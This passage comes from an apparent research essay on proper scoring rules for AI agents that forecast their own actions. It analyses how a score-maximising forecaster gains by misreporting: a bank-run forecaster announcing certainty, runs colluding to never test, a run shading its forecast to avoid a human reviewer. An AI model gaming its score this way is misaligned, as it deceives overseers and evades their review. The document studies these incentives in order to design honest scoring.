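A report of *p* adds the net bet, (2*p* − 1)*w*, to the value of running the tests relative to skipping them. A report of 0.6 therefore makes the agent run the tests only if *w* exceeds 20, and a report below 0.5 gives it an extra reason to skip them. The bets-only score adds 2*pw* instead, so a report of 0.9 makes the agent run the tests when *w* exceeds about 2.2, and no report favours skipping.

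Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, treat this incentive as an advantage. They consider people who hire workers online for tasks such as photographing a particular place. These employers can plan better if each worker predicts when she will do the job and then does it at that time. In the paper's model, the worker reports a probability today, learns tomorrow's weather, and then chooses when to work.

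In one example, a worker expects sun with probability 0.7, cloud with probability 0.2 and rain with probability 0.1. Working in the daytime is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 in cloud and 0 in rain, while working at night is worth 0, 5 and 8. She plans to work in the daytime if it's sunny, work at night if it rains, and flip a coin if it's cloudy, so she reports a 0.8 probability of working in the daytime. A strictly proper scoring rule with a maximum reward of 5 then pays her 4.85 if she works in the daytime and 1.21 if she works at night. With this reward included, daytime work on a cloudy day is worth 9.85 to her and night work 6.21, so she will work in the daytime instead of flipping a coin. The true probability of daytime work is therefore 0.9, not the 0.8 she reported.

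If she reports 0.9 and plans to work in the daytime when it's cloudy, she still wants to follow her plan in every kind of weather after filing the report. Oka and colleagues call such a report self-fulfilling, and they prove that a worker's best report is always self-fulfilling if the rule is strictly proper. A report that didn't match her plan couldn't be best, because she could score higher by changing the report and keeping the plan. A plan she would want to abandon in some weather couldn't be best either, because a different plan would have been better from the start. Oka and colleagues also prove that any rule that isn't strictly proper gives some possible worker a best report that isn't self-fulfilling.

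Her honest report is between 0 and 1 because she doesn't know tomorrow's weather. A score can therefore elicit an intermediate act probability when the agent is waiting for information that will settle its choice. But the reward can still change her plan. If the maximum reward is 10 instead of 5, her best plan is to work in the daytime even in the rain and report 1, for a total of 18. Working at night in the rain and reporting 0.9 gives her about 17.86. Before counting the reward, she gives up an average of 0.8 to be fully predictable. Oka and colleagues show that this kind of loss can't exceed the maximum reward, so a small reward can cause only a small loss.

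The Brier score also penalises an agent for deliberately randomising. If the agent runs the tests with probability *q* and reports *q*, its expected score is −*q*(1 − *q*), even though its forecast is accurate. If the score has weight *w*, running the tests half the time therefore loses *w*/4 compared with always or never running them. A developer might want an agent to test an unpredictable half of all changes, so that nobody can slip bad code into the untested half. If this unpredictability is worth 2, a Brier score with a weight above 8 makes the agent abandon it.

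### When the report shifts the probability

The agent may not be able to choose the act when it reports. Suppose a morning run of the model states a probability, and an afternoon run decides whether to test. The afternoon run knows nothing about the score, but it sometimes reads the forecast in its notes. On one task in five, it follows the forecast and runs the tests with exactly the stated probability. On the other four, it ignores the forecast and runs them with probability 0.3. After a report of *p*, the probability of A is:

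*f*(*p*) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2*p* = 0.24 + 0.2*p*

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses this kind of model, in which the true probability moves part of the way towards the prediction. More generally, let *f*(*p*) = *a* + *bp*, where *b* measures how strongly the report influences the act. At the fixed point, *p* = *a* + *bp*, so *p* = *a*/(1 − *b*). In the example this is 0.24/0.8 = 0.30, the only accurate report available.

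The expected Brier score of a report *p* is −*p*² + 2*pf*(*p*) − *f*(*p*). Substituting *a* + *bp* for *f*(*p*) gives:

Expected score = −(1 − 2*b*)*p*² + (2*a* − *b*)*p* − *a*

If *b* is below 1/2, this is a downward-opening parabola with its peak at:

*p* = (2*a* − *b*)/(2 − 4*b*)

The coding agent's expected score peaks at a report of 0.28/1.2 = 0.233. After that report, it runs the tests with probability 0.287, and its expected score is about −0.2073, compared with −0.21 for the honest report of 0.30. The morning run therefore scores slightly better by understating a probability it could have stated exactly.

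The forecaster gains from a small misreport because its report now affects both parts of the Brier penalty, the squared error (*p* − *f*)² and the unpredictability of the act, *f*(1 − *f*). Boeken and colleagues use the same decomposition to explain why forecasters steer towards events that are easier to predict. Lowering the report from 0.30 to 0.29 creates a squared error of 0.000064 but reduces the unpredictability by about 0.0008. Near the fixed point, a small misreport that makes the act more predictable always reduces the unpredictability by more than it increases the squared error.

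An agent that chooses both the report and the act doesn't face this trade-off, because it can make the act predictable and then report it accurately. Here the morning run controls only its report, so it can't make the act more predictable without making the report less accurate.

When *b* is below ½ and the peak lies between 0 and 1, the best report differs from the fixed point, *p*\*, by *b*(*p*\* − ½)/(1 − 2*b*). The agent therefore reports a probability further from ½ than *p*\* if a higher report makes the act more likely (*b* is positive), and closer to ½ if a higher report makes it less likely. In both cases, the true probability ends up further from ½ than *p*\*.

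| *a* | *b* | Fixed point | Best Brier report | Probability after that report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.233 | 0.287 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.36 | −0.2 | 0.30 | 0.329 | 0.294 |
| 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 |

In the third row, the formula gives a negative number, so the best possible report is 0. The agent claims it will never run the tests, although it runs them 8% of the time. In the last row, *b* is above 1/2, so the parabola no longer has a peak and the best report is always 0 or 1.

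The direction of the error also depends on the score. Under the bets-only score, the best report is *a*/(1 − 2*b*). In the original example this is 0.40, which raises the probability of testing to 0.32, while the honest report is still 0.30. A developer who didn't know about the influence would be given a report of 0.233 under one strictly proper score and 0.40 under another.

### Does every proper scoring rule fail?

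Oesterheld and colleagues show that switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't solve the problem in general. They let *f* be any function from the forecaster's report to the probabilities the forecaster would believe after making that report. The forecaster knows *f*, but the person asking doesn't. They call a report *performatively optimal* if no other report has a higher expected score, taking into account how each report influences the outcome. Their first result is that for any strictly proper rule and any number strictly between 0 and 1, there is an *f* that has that number as its only fixed point but gives some other report a higher expected score.

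If an agent always follows its forecast, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*, every report is accurate, but accurate reports don't all score the same. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.3 scores −0.21 on average, while reporting 0 scores a perfect 0. If the forecast's influence is slightly weaker, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.045 + 0.85*p*, the only accurate report is the fixed point, 0.3. Yet a report of 0 leaves the probability at 0.045 and scores −0.045 on average, which is better than −0.21. The same construction works for every strictly proper rule because the expected score of an honest report is a strictly convex function of the probability. Some other probability therefore always has a higher honest score than 0.3, and a slight loss of accuracy isn't enough to cancel that advantage.

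That theorem shows only that each rule fails for some *f*, which might be unusual. A further theorem shows that failure is the normal case. If *f* is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is performatively optimal.

For a yes-or-no forecast, the reason takes one line of calculus. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score for honestly reporting *p*, let *g*(*p*) be the slope of *G*, and let *g*′(*p*) be the slope of *g*. At an optimal report between 0 and 1:

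*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *g*(*p*)/*g*′(*p*)

The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if the report has no influence at that point (*f*′(*p*) = 0) or the curve *G* is flat there. For the Brier score, *G* is flat only at 0.5, and the right side simplifies to *f*′(*p*)(*p* − ½). In the running example, the right side is 0.2 × (0.233 − 0.5) = −0.053, which is the gap between the report of 0.233 and the probability of 0.287.

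The theorem doesn't apply to fixed points at 0 or 1, so the coding agent can still honestly report 0 if it never runs the tests after saying it won't. The theorem also assumes that influence varies smoothly and at random, so it doesn't cover the case where an operator has removed the influence and *f* is flat everywhere.

### How large are the errors?

Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the error using the steepest slope of *f*, which is the most the probability can move per unit change in the report. For a yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score, the error is at most half that slope. If the slope is *b* everywhere and *b* is below 1, the report is at most *b*/(2 − 2*b*) from the fixed point.

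With a slope of 0.2, these limits are 0.1 for the error and 0.125 for the distance from the fixed point. An agent with *a* = 0.1 reaches both limits. Its fixed point is 0.125, but its best report is 0, and it then runs the tests 10% of the time.

The logarithmic score gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened. With the sign reversed, it is the standard loss for training language models. Its maximum error is about 0.22 times the slope, less than half the Brier score's limit. In the running example, the best report under this score is about 0.248, and the resulting probability is 0.290. The penalty is also infinite if an event happens after a forecast of 0, so the agent would never forecast 0 for testing when it had an 8% chance.

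Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the Brier score to see how large the errors are in less hand-picked cases. For yes-or-no forecasts with slopes between 0 and 1, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 0.5. Above 0.5, they shrank because *f* approaches the case where every report makes itself true.

They then generated 1,000 random ways in which a forecast over five outcomes could influence those outcomes. They stopped 52 calculations that took longer than two minutes and analysed the other 948. The average error of the best report, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and the resulting probabilities, was 0.100. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. The best report's average distance from the fixed point was 0.152.

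These averages come from a toy model with a powerful forecaster. The fitted line implies an average strength of influence of about 0.56, on a scale where 0.2 describes the coding agent that follows its notes on one task in five. The error had a correlation of only 0.31 with the strength of influence, and a slightly higher one, 0.41, with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities. A developer who knows only that her agent's forecasts have a modest influence therefore can't infer much about how accurate they are.

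The incentive to misreport can also be very small. In the running example, the morning run gains less than 0.003 times *w* by reporting 0.233 instead of 0.30, and a forecaster that only roughly maximises its score might not find that gain. The theorems describe an ideal forecaster that knows *f* exactly, and they don't show that any particular language model behaves this way.

### Can a better rule remove the error?

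For yes-or-no forecasts, it almost can. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the developer knows a limit on the slope of *f*, she can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error below any amount she likes. Their solution is an exponential rule, which for a single probability can take this form:

Score = e^(*Kp*) × (1/*K* + *y* − *p*)

For this rule, *g*(*p*)/*g*′(*p*) is 1/*K* at every *p*, so the maximum error is the slope divided by *K*. If the slope is at most 0.2 and the developer wants an error of at most 0.01, she can set *K* to 20. In the running example, the best report is then 0.3125 and the resulting probability is 0.3025.

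The drawback is that the expected penalty for an error varies enormously with the true probability. When *K* is 20, overstating the probability by a given amount lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much at a true probability of 0.75 as at 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained with such a rule might become much worse at forecasting in the range where errors barely affect the score. They also prove that any rule that guarantees a small error, not just the exponential rule, must have penalties that vary this way, and that the variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

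The exponential rule would also be a poor choice for an agent that can choose its act. It rewards a correct, confident forecast of testing about 485 million times as much as one of skipping. Even with the score scaled down to a maximum of *w*, the agent would get almost *w* more for running the tests than for skipping them. A symmetric version, with stakes that grow towards both ends of the price range, removes this incentive and keeps the same limit on the error, but its stakes are still very uneven.

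Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the coding agent can run the full suite, run a few quick tests, or skip testing. A report is then a point in a triangle, and reports with equal honest scores form curves. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an *f* under which moving the report along one of these curves moves the true probabilities towards distributions with higher scores, so the forecaster gains by misreporting. This can't happen with only two outcomes, because there is no curve to move along.

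As far as anyone has proved, the impossibility forces only a small error. For weak influence, the unavoidable error in the theorem's construction is about 0.013 times the slope, or roughly 0.0025 for a slope of 0.2. This is a lower limit, and the best achievable error may be larger. But the theorem is still compatible with a scoring rule for three acts whose worst error would be too small for the developer to care about.

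### More than one accurate forecast

So far, each influence has had a single fixed point. The AI system that forecasts a bank run, in the example from Oesterheld and colleagues, has three. After it publishes a forecast of *p*, the probability of a run is:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the system could honestly publish any of them. Their expected Brier scores are −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09, so the system has a reason to avoid 0.6 but no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a bank run to a 90% chance. The bets-only score is worse for the depositors, since it gives 0.9 an expected score of 0.81 and 0.1 only 0.01. Every strictly proper rule gives its highest honest score to either the lowest or the highest fixed point. An honest system would still be choosing how likely a run is, and its score does not account for the depositors' interests.

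The system can also get its best expected score by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. If it announces that a bank run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 0.946, and its expected Brier score is −0.054, which is better than for any other report, including the fixed points. A system that maximised its expected score would therefore make this announcement, even though it could have published an accurate forecast of 10%.

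An agent's forecasts about itself can have several fixed points for similar reasons. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence. Someone may be right whether she believes she can improve or believes she can't, because the belief may lead her to put in the work or give up. The post recommends choosing the most productive of these beliefs. A commenter replies that a person can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else.

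If the coding agent could accurately forecast either a 10% or a 90% chance that it will test, the developer would presumably prefer 90%. The Brier score doesn't favour either, because both forecasts score −0.09 on average. To encourage testing, she would have to reward it directly, and that reward would no longer measure the agent's belief about whether it will test.

### An agent that does the opposite

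Some agents have no accurate forecast to give, because no probability they report matches the one that results. Suppose the afternoon run reads the morning's forecast and does the opposite, running the tests if the forecast is 0.5 or lower and skipping them if it is higher. A report of 0.2 is wrong because the agent then runs the tests for certain, and a report of 0.8 is wrong because it then skips them for certain.

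Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, gives a less extreme version in which the event has probability 0.25 if the forecast is above 0.5 and 0.8 otherwise. One motivating case is a forecast of Covid infections. If officials lock down whenever the forecast is high, the lockdown prevents the predicted infections, whereas infections spread after a low forecast.

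The Brier score still has a best report in these cases, but that report isn't informative. A report of 0.5 earns −0.25 whatever happens. In Boeken's example and in the case of the contrarian coding agent, every other report scores lower. So the morning run should answer 0.5, and the afternoon run will then certainly run the tests. To the developer, the 0.5 looks like complete uncertainty about whether the tests will be run, although the report has already determined that they will be.

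The fixed point disappears only because the agent's behaviour jumps at 0.5. If *f* is continuous, a fixed point must exist, because *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero at *p* = 0 and at most zero at *p* = 1, so it equals zero for some *p* from 0 to 1. For example, an agent that responds to a forecast of *p* by testing with probability 1 − *p* has a fixed point at 0.5, and the Brier score rewards it for reporting 0.5.

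Even so, a contrarian agent with a fixed point may score better by reporting a different probability. Suppose the afternoon run always tests after a forecast of 0.65 or lower, never tests after a forecast of 0.75 or higher, and tests with a probability that falls smoothly in between. The fixed point is about 0.68, with an expected score of −0.22. A report of 0.65 makes the tests certain and scores about −0.12, which is better despite the forecast's error of 0.35.

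Boeken and colleagues show that an accurate forecast becomes possible again if the forecaster gives a separate probability of the event for each value of the variable through which the forecast affects it, such as whether officials impose a lockdown. This removes the contradiction, but proper scoring rules can still reward false forecasts. In an example they adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker hears the probability of success under each of two actions, chooses the action with the higher probability, and scores only the forecast for that action.

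Suppose the developer asks the coding agent how likely it would be to run the tests on each of two tasks, then assigns it the task with the higher answer. The true probabilities are 0.5 for the first task and 0.25 for the second. If the agent tells the truth, it gets the first task and an expected Brier score of −0.25. If it claims that the first probability is 0.2, it gets the second task and a better expected score of about −0.19. Its forecast for the second task is accurate, and the developer can't check its false forecast for the first because the agent wasn't assigned that task.

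In other arrangements, even the forecasts that the developer checks are false. Boeken describes a case with the same true probabilities where correct forecasts lead to the harder event and a score of −0.25. Reporting 0.4 for both leads to the easier event, whose true probability is 0.25, and gives a score of −0.21. Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem can arise with any proper rule, such as the Brier score, that makes some probabilities easier to forecast than others.

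## Which scoring arrangements make an honest self-forecast pay?

A forecaster that can influence an act can raise its score without getting better at forecasting. It can distort its forecast to make the act easier to predict or, if it also performs the act, choose the act that will score best. Most proposed remedies deal only with distorted forecasts, because their inventors designed them for an adviser whose forecast someone else uses. A developer applying them to a coding agent also has to check whether the agent can still raise its score through its choice of actions.

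### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, might use its answers to manipulate the people who read them. Their *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only for an answer that nobody reads. Normally the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read its answer. With a small probability, they instead erase the answer before anyone reads it, and an automatic system waits for the predicted event and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

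Every answer that people read earns zero, so the oracle can affect its expected reward only through erased answers, which can't influence the event. The standard proof therefore applies again, and the best report is the probability of the event given that nobody sees the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

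The drawback is that the forecast may be wrong once somebody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company on course for a profit of 6 would therefore make 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The only accurate forecast to publish would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones.

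The coding agent can have the same problem. In the running example, the afternoon run tests with probability 0.24 + 0.2*p* after reading a forecast of *p*. Suppose when it finds no forecast in its notes, it always tests on the one task in five where it would have followed the forecast. It then tests with probability 0.44, which is what a counterfactual oracle would report. If the afternoon run reads that report, it tests with probability 0.328. The developer can avoid this discrepancy by keeping the forecast out of the notes on every task, whether or not she scores it.

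After an erasure, the user still has no forecast and might ask another run for one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle might anticipate that people will read the second one's answer, and would then be forecasting a world influenced by a forecast. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also says that the design's safety depends partly on interactions between oracles, the exact counterfactual used, and how the model represents that counterfactual internally.

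Hiding the forecast from the actor works much like Rabinowicz's forgotten bet and has the same limit. It can't be done if an agent decides on its report and its act at the same moment, because the agent then knows the report. Even when separate runs forecast and act, the actor must not be rewarded for the forecast's score. If training rewards the afternoon run for the Brier score of the morning run's forecast, the two can get a perfect score by always forecasting a 0% chance of testing and never testing, even if neither reads what the other wrote.

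### Training the forecaster to take the act as given

A developer could instead train the forecaster to ignore its own influence. Oesterheld and colleagues call a report *performatively stable*, a term from earlier work on machine learning, if it has the highest expected score when the event's probability is held at the value that report produced. A strictly proper rule gives the highest expected score to the report that equals this fixed probability, so a stable report must be a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability it produces.

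Repeated correction can find a forecast that matches the behaviour that follows it. In its morning run, the coding agent forecasts how often it will run the tests. The developer measures how often it does so after that forecast, and the measured frequency becomes the next forecast. Starting from 0.9, the next four forecasts would be 0.42, 0.324, 0.305 and 0.301, approaching the honest answer of 0.30. A forecaster that optimised its Brier score while accounting for its forecast's effect on the agent's behaviour would report 0.233.

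The corrections don't always converge. If the afternoon run tests with probability 1 − *p*, the forecasts alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Moving only a tenth of the way each time would bring them to the fixed point at 0.5. Repeated gradient descent, another method that Oesterheld and colleagues consider, takes such small steps.

If there are several fixed points, the one the forecaster reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank-run example, starting below 0.6 leads to a forecast of 0.1, and starting above 0.6 leads to 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than having an AI system choose a fixed point to serve some goal. But depositors may still face a 90% chance of a bank run because training happened to start at 0.65.

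Ordinary supervised training on past forecasts and acts treats the acts as given, since they are already on record. Reinforcement learning on the score instead tries out different reports and strengthens whichever ones score well, including any that do so by influencing the act. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways a forecaster might exploit its influence even without such training. For example, the model might have learned to search possible reports for the one with the best expected score, or developers might keep only the models that scored best.

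If the forecaster does take the act as given, this remedy works better than erasure for an agent that remembers its forecast, because the target is a forecast that stays accurate once the actor knows it. But the agent must choose its act for other reasons. The coding agent would then skip the tests, and its forecast would settle at 0.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes giving each forecaster a reward equal to its own score minus the average score of its rivals. These rewards always add up to zero. A forecaster that makes the act more predictable raises its rivals' scores too, so it can't gain an advantage that way.

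Suppose two morning runs forecast whether the afternoon run will test, and the afternoon run sees the average of their reports. It tests with probability 0.24 plus 0.2 times that average. The table shows the results when one run reports the fixed point, 0.30, and the other either does the same or lowers its report to 0.275.

| Other run's report | Probability of testing | Its Brier score | Honest run's Brier score | Its joint score |
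|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.3000 | −0.2100 | −0.2100 | 0 |
| 0.275 | 0.2975 | −0.2095 | −0.2090 | −0.0005 |

Shading the report improves the run's own Brier score by 0.0005, so it would be worthwhile if each run were scored separately. But it improves the honest run's score by 0.0010, because the honest run benefits from the more predictable act without misreporting.

This isn't special to 0.275. If one run reports the fixed point *p*\*, the other's expected joint score for a report of *p* is:

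2(*p* − *p*\*)(*f*(*m*) − *m*)

Here *m* is the average of the two reports. If the slope of *f* is below 1 everywhere, *f*(*m*) is less than *m* when *m* is above the fixed point and greater than *m* when *m* is below it. The two brackets then have opposite signs, so any report other than *p*\* loses on average.

Hudson's own theorems concern a somewhat different situation, in which a decision-maker asks several forecasters what would happen under each action she could take. She considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium she takes the action she would have chosen if she had known the true probabilities, and that all the forecasters give honest forecasts for that action. They gain nothing by lying about the other actions, but small errors about those actions don't hurt them either. She could make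 honesty strictly best for every action by always choosing one on which the forecasters disagree, but then slight noise in their forecasts would make her choice random.

Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule achieves this while treating all outcomes alike, so training is unlikely to reward honest conditional forecasts by accident.

Hudson tested zero-sum competition between predictions in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. He trained neural networks to predict the outcomes, and deliberately let the training exploit the predictions' influence on a simulated decision-maker. Without competition, the networks became accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but less accurate overall, and her utility levelled off early. With zero-sum training, both overall accuracy and her utility kept rising. Competition between two different predictions from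 one network also removed manipulation that the network had already learned, and removed it faster than training that gave the network no influence to exploit.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption for human experts, but two runs of one model given the same text have nearly the same information. They also can't gain by colluding, because their scores add up to zero whatever they report.

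Competition causes trouble, however, if one of the forecasters is the actor, because a zero-sum score gives it a reason to surprise its rival, whereas the Brier score gives it a reason to be predictable. Suppose the coding agent chooses its report and its act together, while an outside forecaster reports a probability *r* that it will test. The agent's own forecast will be perfect, so it earns the rival's penalty, which is (1 − *r*)² if it tests and *r*² if it skips. With a weight of 20 and a rival who reports 0, testing is worth 6 + 20 = 26 and skipping is worth 10. If the rival reports 1 instead, skipping is better. The two acts are equally good when *r* is 0.4, since 6 + 7.2 = 10 + 3.2, and in equilibrium the agent tests 40% of the time, although without the contest it would never have tested.

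### Forecasts conditional on the response

A forecast can defeat itself, as when a Covid forecast triggers a lockdown. The forecaster can still be accurate by giving one probability for each possible response. The variable she conditions on must *separate* the forecast from the event, meaning that the forecast can affect the event only through that variable. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can influence which, separation is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

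For the coding agent, the separating variable might be a reminder to run the tests, which the developer adds whenever the morning run's forecast is 0.5 or lower. Suppose the afternoon run executes the tests with probability 0.8 if it gets the reminder and 0.25 if it doesn't. Any single forecast will be wrong, but the morning run can accurately report both conditional probabilities. The afternoon run must not see the forecast, because the forecast could then affect whether it executes the tests other than through the reminder.

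A separating variable is harder to find for an agent that reacts directly to its own forecast. The forecast affects the act through the agent's decision, so the agent would have to forecast the act conditional on that decision. The probability that it tests, given that it has decided to test, is close to 1, so the developer learns almost nothing from it. Conditional forecasts are therefore better suited to an agent whose forecast affects its act through someone else's response.

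A proper score can still reward false reports when forecasts are conditional, as the previous section's two-task example showed. The impossibility theorem of Boeken and colleagues applies whenever a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event scores better than an honest forecast of a hard one, as can happen under the Brier score. Randomising the response doesn't necessarily help, because the theorem still holds when every response has some chance of occurring after every forecast. Boeken and colleagues propose getting around the theorem either by changing what the score measures or by using the developer's own preferences.

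### Scoring the error alone

Steering towards easy events pays only because the Brier penalty includes the event's unpredictability as well as the squared error of the forecast. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an estimate of the squared error by itself. The developer doesn't know the true probability, but she can estimate the error if she observes several outcomes after the same forecast. If the tests run in a fraction *h* of *n* trials, the penalty for a report of *p* is:

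(*h* − *p*)² − *h*(1 − *h*)/(*n* − 1)

Two trials are enough. The formula then reduces to (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂), the product of the forecast's errors in the two trials, where each *y* is 1 if the tests run and 0 if they don't. Here are the penalties for the morning run's honest forecast of 0.30:

| What two afternoon runs do | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both skip | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| One tests and one skips | 0.42 | −0.21 |
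| Both test | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The honest report now has the lowest average penalty, 0.0441 − 0.0882 + 0.0441 = 0. If the morning run instead reports 0.233, the best report under the Brier score, each afternoon run tests with probability 0.287 and the average penalty is about 0.003.

Individual penalties are very noisy, and some are negative, but the noise doesn't affect the incentive as long as the estimate is right on average. The method also works for unconditional forecasts, provided that an accurate one exists. In his 2026 talk, Boeken applied it to the case where reporting 0.4 for both conditional probabilities had scored better than the truth under the Brier score, and the correct forecast became the only optimal one. All fixed points (forecasts that are accurate once made) earn the same average penalty of zero, so if 60% and 90% chances of a bank run are both fixed points, a forecaster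 has no reason to prefer reporting one over the other.

A developer can restart a language model from the same text, forecast included, as often as she likes, whereas nobody can repeat a bank run under identical conditions. This makes scoring forecasts against repeated runs unusually practical for self-forecasts. The method also doesn't penalise an agent for randomising, so the agent can test an unpredictable half of all changes without losing any score.

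Under the error-only score, an agent that cares about its score will still shift its behaviour towards its forecast. Consider again the agent that reported 0.9 in the morning and discovered in the afternoon that the tests were slow. With a weight of 8, the Brier score made it test every time. With the error-only score, if it tests with probability *q*, its total is 10 − 4*q* − 8(0.9 − *q*)², which is highest when *q* is 0.65. This is a smaller effect than the Brier score had, but without any score the agent would not have tested at all.

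### Forecasts that guide a decision

The developer may want forecasts to help her make a choice. In the two-task example, she assigned the agent the task with the higher forecast. The agent's true probabilities were 0.5 and 0.25, and it gained by claiming 0.2 for the first task so that she would assign it the second. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) points out that a decision-maker can check only the forecast for the action she takes. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if she always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster leads her to the right one.

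She can avoid this problem by choosing partly at random. Suppose she assigns the task with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other task 10% of the time, and divides the agent's score by the probability of the assignment she made. Dividing by 0.1 compensates for how rarely she assigns the task with the lower forecast, so both forecasts count equally on average. Honest reports have an expected score of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375. Claiming 0.2 for the first task lowers this to −0.34 − 0.1875 = −0.5275, and the agent gains nothing by changing which task it is likely to get.

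But she sometimes has to assign the task on which the agent is less likely to test. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random. If they make those actions very rare, training a model on the resulting scores takes a huge amount of data.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) ask which rules make an expert honest both in recommending an action and in forecasting its outcome. One approach is to pay the expert in proportion to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker, so that both want the best action. Boeken and colleagues note that an honest forecast is then optimal, but any other forecast that leads to the same action earns just as much.

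Their solution is to add a small, strictly proper score that is too weak to make a worse action attractive. Say the developer values a task at 1 if the agent runs the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Expected values for the two tasks then differ by 0.25, so she can safely add 0.2 × (1 − squared error):

| Report for the first task | Task assigned | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | First | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 |
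| 0.6 | First | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.648 |
| 0.2 | Second | 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125 |

She has to be able to state her preferences and know roughly how far apart the actions are. Hudson considers having to specify preferences a serious obstacle in general, though it is a mild one when she only wants the tests to run.

If the same agent makes the forecasts and does the work, she is now rewarding it for testing. With a large enough weight, it will test on both tasks, and the honest forecast for each will be 1. She gets the behaviour she wanted but doesn't learn how often the agent would test without the reward.

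### Forecasters with interests or power of their own

A forecaster may also care about what people do with its forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*, which sets the forecaster's payment so that it and his private benefit add up to a proper score.

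Suppose a morning run forecasts whether another run will test, and the developer sends in a human reviewer if the forecast is below 0.5. Avoiding the review is worth 0.3 to the morning run, on the same scale as its Brier score. If its credence is 0.4, an honest report has an expected score of −0.24 and brings in the reviewer, while a report of 0.5 avoids the review and has an expected value of −0.25 + 0.3 = 0.05. The developer can remove this incentive by adding 0.3 to the Brier score whenever she sends the reviewer. The run then gets the extra 0.3 whatever it forecasts, so an honest report again has the highest expected value.

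Setting the right compensation requires knowing how much each decision is worth to the forecaster. If avoiding the reviewer is actually worth 0.35, the run still has 0.05 to gain, and it will report 0.5 whenever its credence is between about 0.28 and 0.5. Boutilier derives general limits on how far such a forecaster will misreport and how much the decision-maker can lose. The limits are tighter when the scoring rule penalises small errors more heavily, especially near the probabilities where the decision changes.

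Boutilier's forecaster can't affect whether it rains, but an agent forecasting its own act chooses what happens. Fully compensating the agent for its preference between acts would defeat the purpose of the forecast. The coding agent prefers skipping the tests by 4, so full compensation would mean a reward of 4 for running them. It would then be indifferent between running and skipping them, and the preference that made its behaviour predictable would no longer determine what it does.

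Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) consider forecasters who can influence the event they are predicting. They point out that a prediction market on terrorism could encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully could encourage sabotage. They characterise the proper scoring rules that are *principal-aligned*, meaning that the rules may change how a forecaster acts but never give the forecaster an incentive to act against the interests of the person paying.

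By that standard, a developer who wants the tests to run should prefer the previous section's bets-only score to the Brier score, because the bets-only score never rewards skipping tests. This protection can be expensive. Shi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism costs more than one without the guarantee by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

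## Does an agent that is still deciding have a probability for its act?

A proper scoring rule rewards an agent for reporting its credence, so the agent needs to have one. Some philosophers deny that the coding agent has a credence about what it will do while it is still choosing between running the tests (option A) and skipping them (option B). If the developer asks at that moment, the agent can still produce a number, but on their view the number can't be an honest or a dishonest report, because the agent has no credence to report.

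Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. The betting arguments for it showed that ordinary bets can't reveal an agent's probability for its own act, but the agent may still have one. Defenders of the view also argue from the nature of choice, and most of those arguments don't depend on measuring belief with bets.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

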